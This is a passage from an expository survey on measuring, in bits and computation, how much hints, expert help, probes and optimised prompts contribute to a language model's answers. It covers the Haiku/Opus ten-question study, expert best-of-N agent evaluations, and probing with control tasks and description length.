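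Achille and Soatto measure something closer to how much computation a sensible search would need to find a correct answer, assuming that a checker can recognise one. Let F(t) be the probability that the model finds a correct answer within t steps. If we stop every attempt after t steps and start again, we need 1/F(t) attempts on average, so the expected work is at most t/F(t). Their measure is the lowest value of t/F(t) over all limits t.

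Suppose a model has the following chances of proving a theorem, and no other limit does better:

| Limit per attempt (tokens) | Chance of success | Limit divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 200,000 |

Without the hint, the search cost is 50,000 tokens. If the hint gives the model a 50% chance within 1,000 tokens, and 1,000 is now the best limit, the search cost falls to 2,000 tokens. That is a reduction by a factor of 25, or 4.6 bits. The median number of tokens falls from 100,000 to 1,000, a reduction of 6.6 bits.

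Dividing a program's running time by its chance of success keeps lucky guesses from making it look fast. Achille and Soatto's example is a search for an unknown string of n bits. A program that guesses the first k bits and searches for the rest needs only 2^(n−k) steps, but its guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Time divided by probability is therefore 2ⁿ for every k, just as Levin's sum stayed at 100 bits however much of the proof the program contained.

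The ordinary average running time would be a poor substitute, because even a small chance of never finishing makes it infinite. Rare, extremely long attempts can also make it infinite, even if every attempt finishes. A solver can avoid these by restarting after a time limit, and it doesn't need to know the best limit in advance. Standard restart schedules, which mix short attempts with longer ones, come within a logarithmic factor of the search cost. The 2026 journal version of *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* adds that the solver must be able to restart or undo its actions. This is usually possible when writing a proof or testing code in isolation, but not when the solver's actions permanently affect the outside world.

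For a fixed line of thought, a prompt divides the search cost by the ratio of the line's probability with the prompt to its probability without it. A prompt whose 10 bits are all relevant makes that line 1,024 times as likely, and so could shorten a search from 17 hours to a minute. A complete plan removes the search and leaves only the time needed to carry it out. This calculation assumes that the line of thought is equally long with and without the prompt, so it leaves out the further reduction when a hint leads to a shorter solution. The search cost itself and Pass's measure both account for that reduction.

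When a checker is available, a simple identity connects the two approaches. Call q(δ) the cost within which a fraction δ of the model's attempts succeed. Pass normally takes the logarithm of this cost at δ = ½. If we instead allow any δ and add log₂(1/δ) bits for how rarely an attempt is that good, the lowest total is

min over δ of { log₂ q(δ) + log₂(1/δ) } = log₂ of the search cost.

The table contains both sides of this identity. In it, q(δ) is 1,000 tokens when δ is 1%, 10,000 when δ is 20%, and 100,000 when δ is 50%. Dividing each token count by its δ gives the last column. Pass credits Achille with pointing out the connection.

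The two approaches therefore differ in which attempts they count. Achille and Soatto choose the fraction of attempts that minimizes the computation the search needs, because this is close to what a search with a checker would use. Pass objects that this minimum may depend on attempts that almost never happen. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing the decisive idea and finishing within 100 tokens, while every other way of searching takes at least 10¹³ tokens. The minimum is then 10¹¹ tokens, entirely because of this rare event, but an evaluator with a few thousand samples would almost certainly never see it. With a fixed fraction such as one half, a modest number of samples is enough.

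But the median fails on hard problems with a checker. If fewer than half of the model's attempts ever lead to an accepted proof, the median is infinite and the value of a hint is undefined. Many of the hints people most want to value are for such problems. An evaluator could use the best 1% of attempts instead, but would then need more than 20,000 lines of thought per condition for Pass's guarantee to hold with 95% confidence.

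Pass also suggests, as a compromise, trying only a few fractions, such as ½, ¼ and ⅛, and adding one, two or three bits respectively for their rarity. This makes the estimate manageable and includes some problems that the model usually fails. But if every successful attempt is rarer than the smallest fraction on the list, the bit count is still infinite.

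## Hints, answered questions and selection among attempts

A search with restarts needs something that can recognise a correct answer, and whoever recognises it is helping the model. This help may not look like a prompt. For example, an expert might answer the model's questions with yes or no, or silently read a hundred drafts and keep one.

A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit of information. Choosing one of N attempts supplies at most log₂ N bits, or about 6.6 bits for 100 attempts. Predictable answers supply less, so if "yes" was 80% likely beforehand, the answer supplies 0.72 bits on average.

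These limits hold because a model could guess the help. Suppose it flips a coin to answer each of ten yes-or-no questions instead of asking the expert. All ten flips match the expert's answers in one of every 1,024 attempts on average, and in those attempts the model does as well as it would have with the expert. So the expert's ten answers can make success at most 1,024 times as likely as coin flips would. Compared with a model that never guesses, a single answer can have a prompt value far above one bit, for the same reason that a short key can.

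An expert who selects among a model's attempts also supplies part of the answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than Np. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, perfect selection from 100 attempts raises the success rate to 9.5%, a gain of 6.57 bits. A model that already succeeds half the time can gain at most one bit, however many attempts the expert reads.

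An expert who rejects attempts until one is right may say "no" hundreds of times, but these rejections convey very little information. At a success rate of one in 1,000, each "no" carries 0.0014 bits because the expert was almost certain to say it. The final "yes" carries about 10 bits, and the whole series carries about 11.4 bits on average.

Whether selecting among k attempts adds outside information depends on who selects. A program that checks proofs can help by picking the right one out of k, but its verdicts follow from the attempts themselves and the model could run the same program, so it saves computation without adding outside information. An examiner who compares the k answers with an official solution adds up to log₂ k bits. This affects pass@k, a common score that counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. In the Olympiad tests, MathArena let each model choose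 among its own 32 drafts, which added no outside information. If the graders had marked all 32 and reported the best, they would have supplied up to 5 bits per problem.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

Rinberg and colleagues tested how close a small model can get to a larger model's performance when the larger one gives it ten one-bit answers. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models from late 2025, Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.5. Haiku tries to solve a problem, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus answers them, and Haiku uses the answers to revise its solution.

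Only the answers count towards the ten bits, because Haiku wrote the questions. Like Shannon's twin, a receiver with an identical copy of Haiku, the same problem and the same settings could regenerate them word for word. Opus does learn something from the questions, but the count includes only information passed from Opus to Haiku.

The table gives the share of problems that were answered correctly after the exchange, among those that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved. In the last column, Opus both wrote and answered the questions.

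| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
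| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

The paper's headline result is that ten bits from Opus, given in answer to Haiku's questions, recover 23% to 72% of the gap on the five easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the three harder ones. But Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions and received no bits. When the benchmarks are weighted by their number of problems, Haiku recovered about 107 of the 557 problems alone and about 118 with Opus's answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from having Haiku go over its work again.

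Even the 107 probably include some luck, because Rinberg and colleagues sorted the problems by a single run of each model. When Haiku retried 39 AIME problems that all three models in the study had solved, it missed 59% of them. On a second try, it would presumably also have solved some of the problems it had failed, without any questions.

The result also held when OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B replaced Haiku as the small model. On each of seven benchmarks, Opus's answers added between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points to the score GPT-OSS-120B got by answering on its own.

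It is also unclear whether Opus saw the official answer while responding. Rinberg and colleagues write in the main text that it did, but in an appendix that it used its own solution. In a separate version, Opus had only its own solution, and a judge could end the exchange early. Average recovery, which now included problems that Opus had failed, was 22.0% with Opus's answers and 21.9% with Haiku's own. The early stopping makes the comparison harder to interpret, but this version gives no sign that the ten bits helped.

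One of the printed examples shows that Haiku's answer can improve even when Opus answers its question incorrectly. The problem asks for the total cost of a shopping list with a 10% tax on the nonfood items. The food costs $5 and the rest costs $11 with tax, so the total is $16. Haiku asks whether $16 is correct, and Opus answers "no", but Haiku's revised answer is still right. Rinberg and colleagues credit this "no" with revealing an arithmetic error, but Opus was wrong to reject $16.

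### Could ten bits simply name the answer?

For several of these benchmarks, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to convey the whole answer. GPQA has four options, so two questions can identify the right one, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that ten bits are more than the answer contains. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so Haiku could have found each one in ten questions by asking whether it was above 499 and then continuing to halve the range. Since Opus had solved all 34 problems in this group, this strategy should have recovered nearly all the answers without Haiku doing any mathematics.

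Haiku recovered about two. Most of its questions were about its own working, where a "yes" often confirms something it already treated as true. The answers could supply at most ten bits, and they seem to have supplied much less useful information than that.

Seventeen yes-or-no questions could give a small model the first five decimals of √17, although Rinberg and colleagues write that no series of such questions would help a model that can't work them out. The small model has no reason to ask for the digits that way, and an evaluator who wants to measure help with reasoning would have to forbid such questions.

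The number of bits is more informative when the answer is long, because ten bits can't spell out a Python program, though they can select one from 1,024 candidates. On the programming benchmark, Opus's answers raised Haiku's score by only 1.5 points. Allowing 100 questions instead of ten didn't reliably help either, so the number of bits was apparently not what limited Haiku. Recovery rose from 23.3% to 27.6% on GSM8K and fell slightly on programming and Humanity's Last Exam.

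Results on programming and Humanity's Last Exam improved far more when Opus also wrote the questions, but Haiku can't regenerate those questions, so they would have to be sent to it. At the flat rate, ten questions of 20 tokens each take about 3,300 bits, which the count of ten bits leaves out. A well-chosen question can also be a hint whatever the answer is. For example, "Did you check that the two roots are different?" directs a model's attention to the roots before anyone replies.

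Rinberg and colleagues also compare the ten bits with the length of Opus's full responses, measured at the flat rate, and get compression ratios of roughly 270 to 1,800. These ratios overstate the compression, because Haiku only has to reach the same final answer, not reproduce the response. An AIME answer takes about 10 bits, so the ratio for that benchmark is about one if only the answer is counted.

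### Expert bits

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use the amount of help a model received to estimate how likely it was to succeed without help. They wanted success rates for tasks that an agent, a model that can run commands and use tools, almost never completes. If an agent succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and each attempt takes hours, nobody can measure the rate by repeating the task.

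Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe and test the solution, called expert best-of-N. At every step, the evaluator samples N possible next messages from the agent and sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the expert has supplied

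log₂ (i × (i + 1)) bits.

Choosing the first message on the list counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.6 bits and the tenth as 6.8. These are code lengths that assign message i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), and the probabilities add up to one over an endless list. Adding the bits from all the steps and converting the total back into a probability gives the estimated chance that the agent would succeed alone. If an expert picks the first, second and fifth messages in a three-step task, the help totals 8.5 bits, and the estimated chance is 2⁻⁸·⁵, or about one in 360.

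Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N as a fallback. They first ran the whole task repeatedly, and if the agent never succeeded, they divided the task into milestones and multiplied the success rates. If an agent passes each of two milestones one time in 20, its estimated success rate on the whole task is one in 400, or 8.6 bits. The expert stepped in only at milestones where the agent made no progress. If that failed too, they used the probability the model assigned to a human-written solution, whose negative logarithm is the code length of that exact solution.

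According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, agents built on those models were not close to succeeding on most tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves.

To see whether expert bits predict success, Højmark and colleagues chose ten easier tasks, for which they could measure the real success rate in 100 runs. The agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now long out of date. For the expert estimate, they averaged three assisted runs per task, leaving out any that failed. The last column of the table, which covers six of the tasks, shows an alternative they proposed.

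| Task | Real success rate | Estimate from expert bits | Estimate from share of useful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a simple program twice | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Write three scripts that build on each other | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
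| Submit 1, then keep doubling it | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

The expert estimates were too low for all ten tasks, by a factor of about four at best and several hundred at worst. They also barely tracked the real rates. The doubling task was the easiest of the ten for the agents but received one of the lowest estimates.

The doubling task also shows why. It has eight steps, and the agent almost always gets each one right, so the expert can take the first message every time. But even taking the first message uses one bit, so the eight steps use eight bits. This corresponds to a chance of one in 256, the 0.4% in the table.

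Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can turn expert bits into success rates. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, adds an expert bit but barely changes the real success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many expert bits as a hard one, so a formula would wrongly give both the same success rate.

This is the same problem as with exact wording. The bits measure the information needed to specify the expert's particular path through the task, although many others might have worked. If nine out of ten messages would have made progress, the step needs only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits of help.

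The alternative in the table's last column uses this idea. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a longer account of the same project, calls it the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert records the share of sampled messages that make progress and continues with the best one. The estimate is the product of these shares. The estimates came much closer to the real rates, though the one for freon was still far too low. The method assumes that an agent never recovers after a message the expert rejects, which becomes less realistic as models get better at correcting their mistakes. It also hasn't been shown to work on rare successes, where evaluators would need it most.

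Underestimates are the dangerous error here, because an evaluator could conclude that a model almost never does something harmful when it does it quite often. Expert bits also depend on the expert, since a person who sees promise in the second message will report less help than one who sees none until the ninth.

The milestone tests revealed a type of help that counting choices does not measure. For the program-modification task, the milestone estimate was 0.1% when the agent started the second half from its own first half, and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. The real rate under the same grading was 1%. The agent's own first halves were technically correct but poor, and replacing them with better work raised the estimate by roughly five bits. An evaluator who gives a model a finished first step may therefore also be making the later steps easier.

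A July review of metrics for agents by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, bases every metric on two curves that show how the scores of an agent and a human rise as they use more money, tokens or time. An expert's help could be counted as the price of the expert's time. But this would measure the expert's effort, so a decisive hint that took ten seconds to give would add little to the total.

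Pass allows something similar for models that consult outside tools while thinking. The evaluator assigns each call a number of tokens and adds it to the tokens used for thinking. A question to an expert might count as 1,000 tokens, so asking lowers the total only if it saves more than 1,000 tokens of thinking. This avoids counting bits, but the evaluator has to choose how many tokens each call counts for. It also requires a helper that can start afresh for every attempt, which a person who has already watched the model fail 20 times can't do.

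### Long conversations

In a long conversation, help takes all these forms at once. Pass's message-by-message method credits a person with the bits by which each of their messages lowers the cost of the final answer, and the model's replies account for the rest. Some invented figures for a proof that takes 500 bits at the start:

| Event | Bits still needed | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Person suggests a method | 440 | 60 |
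| Model works out what follows from it | 300 | 140 |
| Person points out an error | 280 | 20 |
| Model repairs the argument | 90 | 190 |
| Person asks for a fuller final version | 70 | 20 |

The person is credited with 100 bits and the model's replies with 330, and the model supplies the last 70 when it writes the proof. This division can be badly misleading. The model's first reply saves 140 bits only because the person had suggested that method. If the model would never have tried the method alone, the person arguably deserves credit for much of the 140. But if it would have tried the method a minute later anyway, even the 60 bits credited to the person for the suggestion are too many. We can't tell from the transcript which is true, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the suggestion.

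To measure how much a message contributed to the answer, an evaluator could replace it with something neutral, such as "go on", and let the model continue from there many times. This works for a single message. To go further, the person would have to respond to replies they never received, and they can't respond as they would have the first time because they now know how the conversation turned out.

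The transcript also omits some of the help that people give. Someone who regenerates a reply 15 times and keeps the best of the 16 has supplied up to 4 bits without typing anything. Doing this at 50 points in a conversation supplies up to 200 bits. Help from abandoned chats is even harder to count. A researcher might discuss a problem with a model for a week, learn which approaches fail, and then open a new conversation with a short, excellent prompt. The final transcript shows none of the failed attempts that shaped that prompt.

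The best-known recent case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that his guidance mattered more early on than at the end, though nobody seems to have measured how much it contributed.

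Measuring how much the guidance raised the probability of the exact text would be nearly meaningless. The proof that Alpöge released consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A version posted five days later has 76,000 lines, as Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even at one bit per line, specifying the exact text would take 17 million bits for the first version and 76,000 for the second, though both prove the same theorem.

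The length of the guidance wouldn't show how much of the answer it supplied either. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per letter, 10,000 words of advice would take about 60,000 bits, easily enough for a detailed outline of a proof. Counting bits works well for ten yes-or-no answers because ten bits can't hold much, but after weeks of conversation the upper limit on what the guidance could have supplied is too high to rule anything out.

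The remaining target is whether Lean accepts the proof. An evaluator could give the same model the problem without Alpöge's guidance, run it many times, and compare the computation it needs with what the original project used. If none of the unaided runs succeeded, the result would be only a lower limit on the value of the guidance, and each run might use as much computation as the original project. The evaluator would also need the original version of Claude, because the proof is now public and later models may have been trained on it.

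## Description length in probing: is the answer in the model or in the reader?

Before anyone measured prompts in bits, researchers studying grammar in language models had a similar problem. A model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and nobody can tell a noun from a verb by looking at the numbers. So researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from its representation.

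If a probe identifies parts of speech from a model's representations with 97% accuracy, the model may encode parts of speech in a form the probe can read. But the probe was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled words, so it may have learned from the labels that "dog" is a noun and used the representations only to identify the word. The same doubt applies to prompts, since a prompt may draw out an answer the model already had or supply one it lacked.

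### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe could learn from its labels alone. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that the probe had something to learn. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. The model can't have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word.

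A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The figures below are for the first layer above the word vectors in ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

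The large probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on made-up tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising. The control shows that the probe had the capacity to memorise the real tags, but not that it did.

Selectivity is harder to interpret when it is used to compare two representations. With a linear probe, accuracy on the real tags was slightly higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer may represent grammar better, or it may just make words harder to tell apart, which lowers accuracy on the control task's random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one,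 so that accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity.

### Sending the labels and the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a code length. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe gives the right labels high probabilities, so they take fewer bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message has to convey that as well. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary tags will take many bits to convey, however accurate it is.

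The obvious method, sending the probe's weights and then the labels, is very inefficient for neural networks. Voita and Titov's main probe has about two million weights, which would take 66 million bits at 32 bits each. Sending the labels without a probe takes only about 5 million bits if each label gets the same number of bits.

Their variational code sends each weight only as precisely as the predictions need. Alice and Bob first agree on a distribution α over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the rest. The total length is

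KL(β‖α) + the average, over weights drawn from β, of Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a representation and yᵢ its label. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits it takes to get from α to β. Suppose α spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and β confines it to an eighth of that range. The weight then costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A weight that could lie anywhere in the range without harming the predictions costs nothing. Because training minimises the whole sum, it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe.

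The prequential code, which Voita and Titov call the online code, never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and the training procedure, and then go through the labels in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block at the flat rate.
2. Alice and Bob each train the probe on that block and end up with identical weights.
3. Alice sends the next block, using the trained probe's probabilities.
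4. They both retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If the first block has t labels and there are K possible labels, the length is

t log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum covers all later labels, and p for each one comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. The probe thus always pays for a label before learning from it.

Some invented figures for 1,600 words and four possible tags show how this separates learning a rule from memorising a list:

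| Labels | Bits per real tag | Bits for the block | Bits per random tag | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 80 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 1.0 | 400 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Total | | 520 | | 1,490 |

Suppose that after training on all 1,600 labels, both probes need 0.1 bits per label. They would score equally well on an ordinary test, but the random tags took almost three times as many bits to send as the real ones. Subtracting the 160 bits that the finished probe would need for the whole set leaves 360 bits for the real tags and 1,330 for the random ones. Voita and Titov interpret this remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself.

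Later work describes the remainder differently. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a simple model is one that learns quickly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) treats it as a penalty for the model's complexity. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* applies nearly the same subtraction to fine-tuning.

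### Where accuracy gave the wrong ranking

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ELMo and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without using the rest of the sentence. The code lengths are in thousands of bits, with real tags first and random tags second.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random | Variational code, real / random | Prequential code, real / random |
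|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted the made-up grammar's random tags with 96.3% accuracy, which was higher than its accuracy on the real tags. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe had to see a great many labels before it could predict them that accurately.

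Code lengths also gave more consistent results than accuracy when the researchers changed the probe. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten combinations of probe depth and width, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. For the real tags, which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but layer 1 consistently had the shorter code. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity was higher for layer 2. The two measures disagree because selectivity increases when it is harder to tell from a layer which word it represents, whereas the code length for the real tags doesn't depend on the random ones.

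The variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each. They shrank to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random tags. Training set the probe's size here, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to look for a suitably small probe by hand.

A further test used an ELMo whose weights above layer 0 were random. On another set of part-of-speech labels, a probe got 95.7% accuracy from layer 1 of this random model and 97.8% from the trained one, a small gap that suggests training made little difference. The prequential codes differed more, at 294,000 bits for the random model and 192,000 for the trained one. Layer 0 alone took 462,000 bits, so even the random layer was much better. Random mixing apparently passes on some useful information about neighbouring words, even though the model has not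 learned how to combine them.

In the ELMo experiment with random tags, the prequential code was only 6% to 17% longer than the variational one. The two are not typically this close. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes were often much too long and prequential ones followed performance on new data more closely. Both lengths are upper bounds, because a better probe or training procedure might shorten them.

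### The sentence already contains the answer

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) raised a more basic objection. A language model computes its representations from the sentence alone. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, a computation can't add information about anything outside its input. The representations therefore can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does.

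If no two sentences give the same representations, the representations can't contain less information than the sentence either. Somebody with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the numbers. So a perfect probe would always find as much grammar in the representation as in the sentence, whatever the model has learned. The assumption of distinct representations looks sound. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites recent proofs that transformers with real-valued representations preserve everything in their input.

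Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is no real difference between a probe that finds grammar and one that learns it. They recommended using the most accurate probe available, since every probe gives a lower bound on the information and the most accurate gives the tightest. The best possible probe for Hewitt and Liang's random tags is a lookup table, but Pimentel and colleagues objected to penalising memorisation because knowing a language includes a good deal of it.

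Their own experiments compared BERT, another language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word the same representation in every sentence. In English, a part-of-speech tag carries 3.61 bits. A probe given fastText's representations left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and one given BERT's left 0.23. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, its largest advantage was 12%.

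BERT did worse in some languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, for example. Perfect probes could not give this result, because BERT's representation of a word also identifies the word. The real probes had limited data and couldn't extract all the information in the representations. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a model might make grammatical information easier to extract without adding any, and asked for a proper definition of "easier".

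Unlimited search causes the same difficulty for hints. In both cases the theory is correct, but it assumes a reader with unlimited time, whereas the help works by saving time.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition that names the reader. Let V be the set of predictors the reader is able to use. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the average code length under the best predictor in that set:

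H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader sees nothing. The V-information that X gives about Y is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, a computation can create usable information. Suppose X is two random binary digits and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A linear probe gets nothing from X, because neither digit alone helps predict Y, and neither does any weighted sum of the two. If a model adds a third number that is 1 when the digits differ, the same probe can read off Y, and the V-information rises from 0 bits to 1, while Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit both before and after. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes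 the message readable.

This answers the objection, but every figure now depends on the choice of V. The definition also uses the best predictor in V without counting the labels needed to find it. If V includes large probes, a representation has plenty of V-information about Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because some probe in V has memorised them. Code length reflects how many labels are needed to find that probe, so it still distinguishes the random tags from the real ones.

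V may also be built from a language model. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of all the predictors that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can produce. Prompt value resembles V-information when V contains only one predictor, the model as it is. Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore X, which guarantees that V-information, an average, is never negative. A fixed language model does not come with a predictor that ignores the prompt, so a bad type of prompt can do harm even on average.

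The data-processing objection has come up again for training data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules and the learning method have short descriptions, so by Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues instead measure what a learner with limited computing power takes from its data. Their simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is essentially how Voita and Titov measured the description length of a probe.

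### Prompts trained on a model that knows nothing

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, applied the idea of a control to prompts. They used LAMA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can complete sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". It covers 41 types of fact, such as birthplaces and manufacturers, with up to 1,000 facts of each type. With prompts written by people, BERT got 31.1% right. Other researchers had raised this to 42.2% with AutoPrompt, which uses other facts of the same type to search for a better string of tokens. Zhong and colleagues reached 48.6% with OptiPrompt, which trains vectors instead of choosing tokens.

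Some of the 48.6% of facts that BERT got right may have come from patterns the prompts learned in training, rather than from knowledge that earlier prompts had failed to bring out. None of the test facts were in the training data, but patterns in that data could still help with guessing them. For example, 72% of the places in the "continent" category were in Antarctica. A simple word-counting classifier, with no language model, got 24.6% of LAMA right, partly by learning that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

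To test whether prompts could pick up such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contained no facts. For this comparison, they used a slightly reduced version of LAMA.

| Method | Trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | 30.6% | not tested |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
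| Fine-tuning the whole model | 51.9% | 19.8% |

OptiPrompt recovered almost a fifth of the facts from a network that contained none of them, so those answers must have come from OptiPrompt's training data. Most were the most frequent answer of their type.

AutoPrompt's score of 0.0% on the random network doesn't show that its prompts learn nothing. On the trained BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six types of fact that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them follows a person's name with "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT then gives the person's position as "bishop" in every case. The search had failed on the random network because that network's output was hard to steer with a prompt. A test on a control model can therefore underestimate how much a prompt has learned.

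A short prompt can do this because naming one common answer takes only about 15 bits. BERT's vocabulary has about 29,000 tokens, so AutoPrompt's five tokens hold about 74 bits, counting every token as equally likely. That is far too few for hundreds of separate facts, but more than enough for one common answer. Even adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of people whom BERT called bishops from 9.5% to 50.9%. When many questions share an answer, success on unseen questions doesn't prove that the answers came from the model rather than the prompt.

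We also can't subtract 19.9% from 50.8% to find what share of the facts BERT had stored, since it may have stored some of the ones that were easy to guess. Zhong and colleagues split the facts into easy ones, which at least one of three control classifiers could predict, and hard ones, which none could. On the 10,546 easy facts, OptiPrompt scored 75.6%, compared with 41.5% for prompts written by people. On the 23,493 hard facts, it scored 33.0%, compared with 24.3%. The improvement on the hard facts is better evidence that OptiPrompt retrieved facts stored in BERT, although a better classifier might have predicted some of those too. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) described it as still unclear how much of the gain from optimised prompts came from knowledge in the prompts themselves.

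### Does an explanation add anything to the answer?

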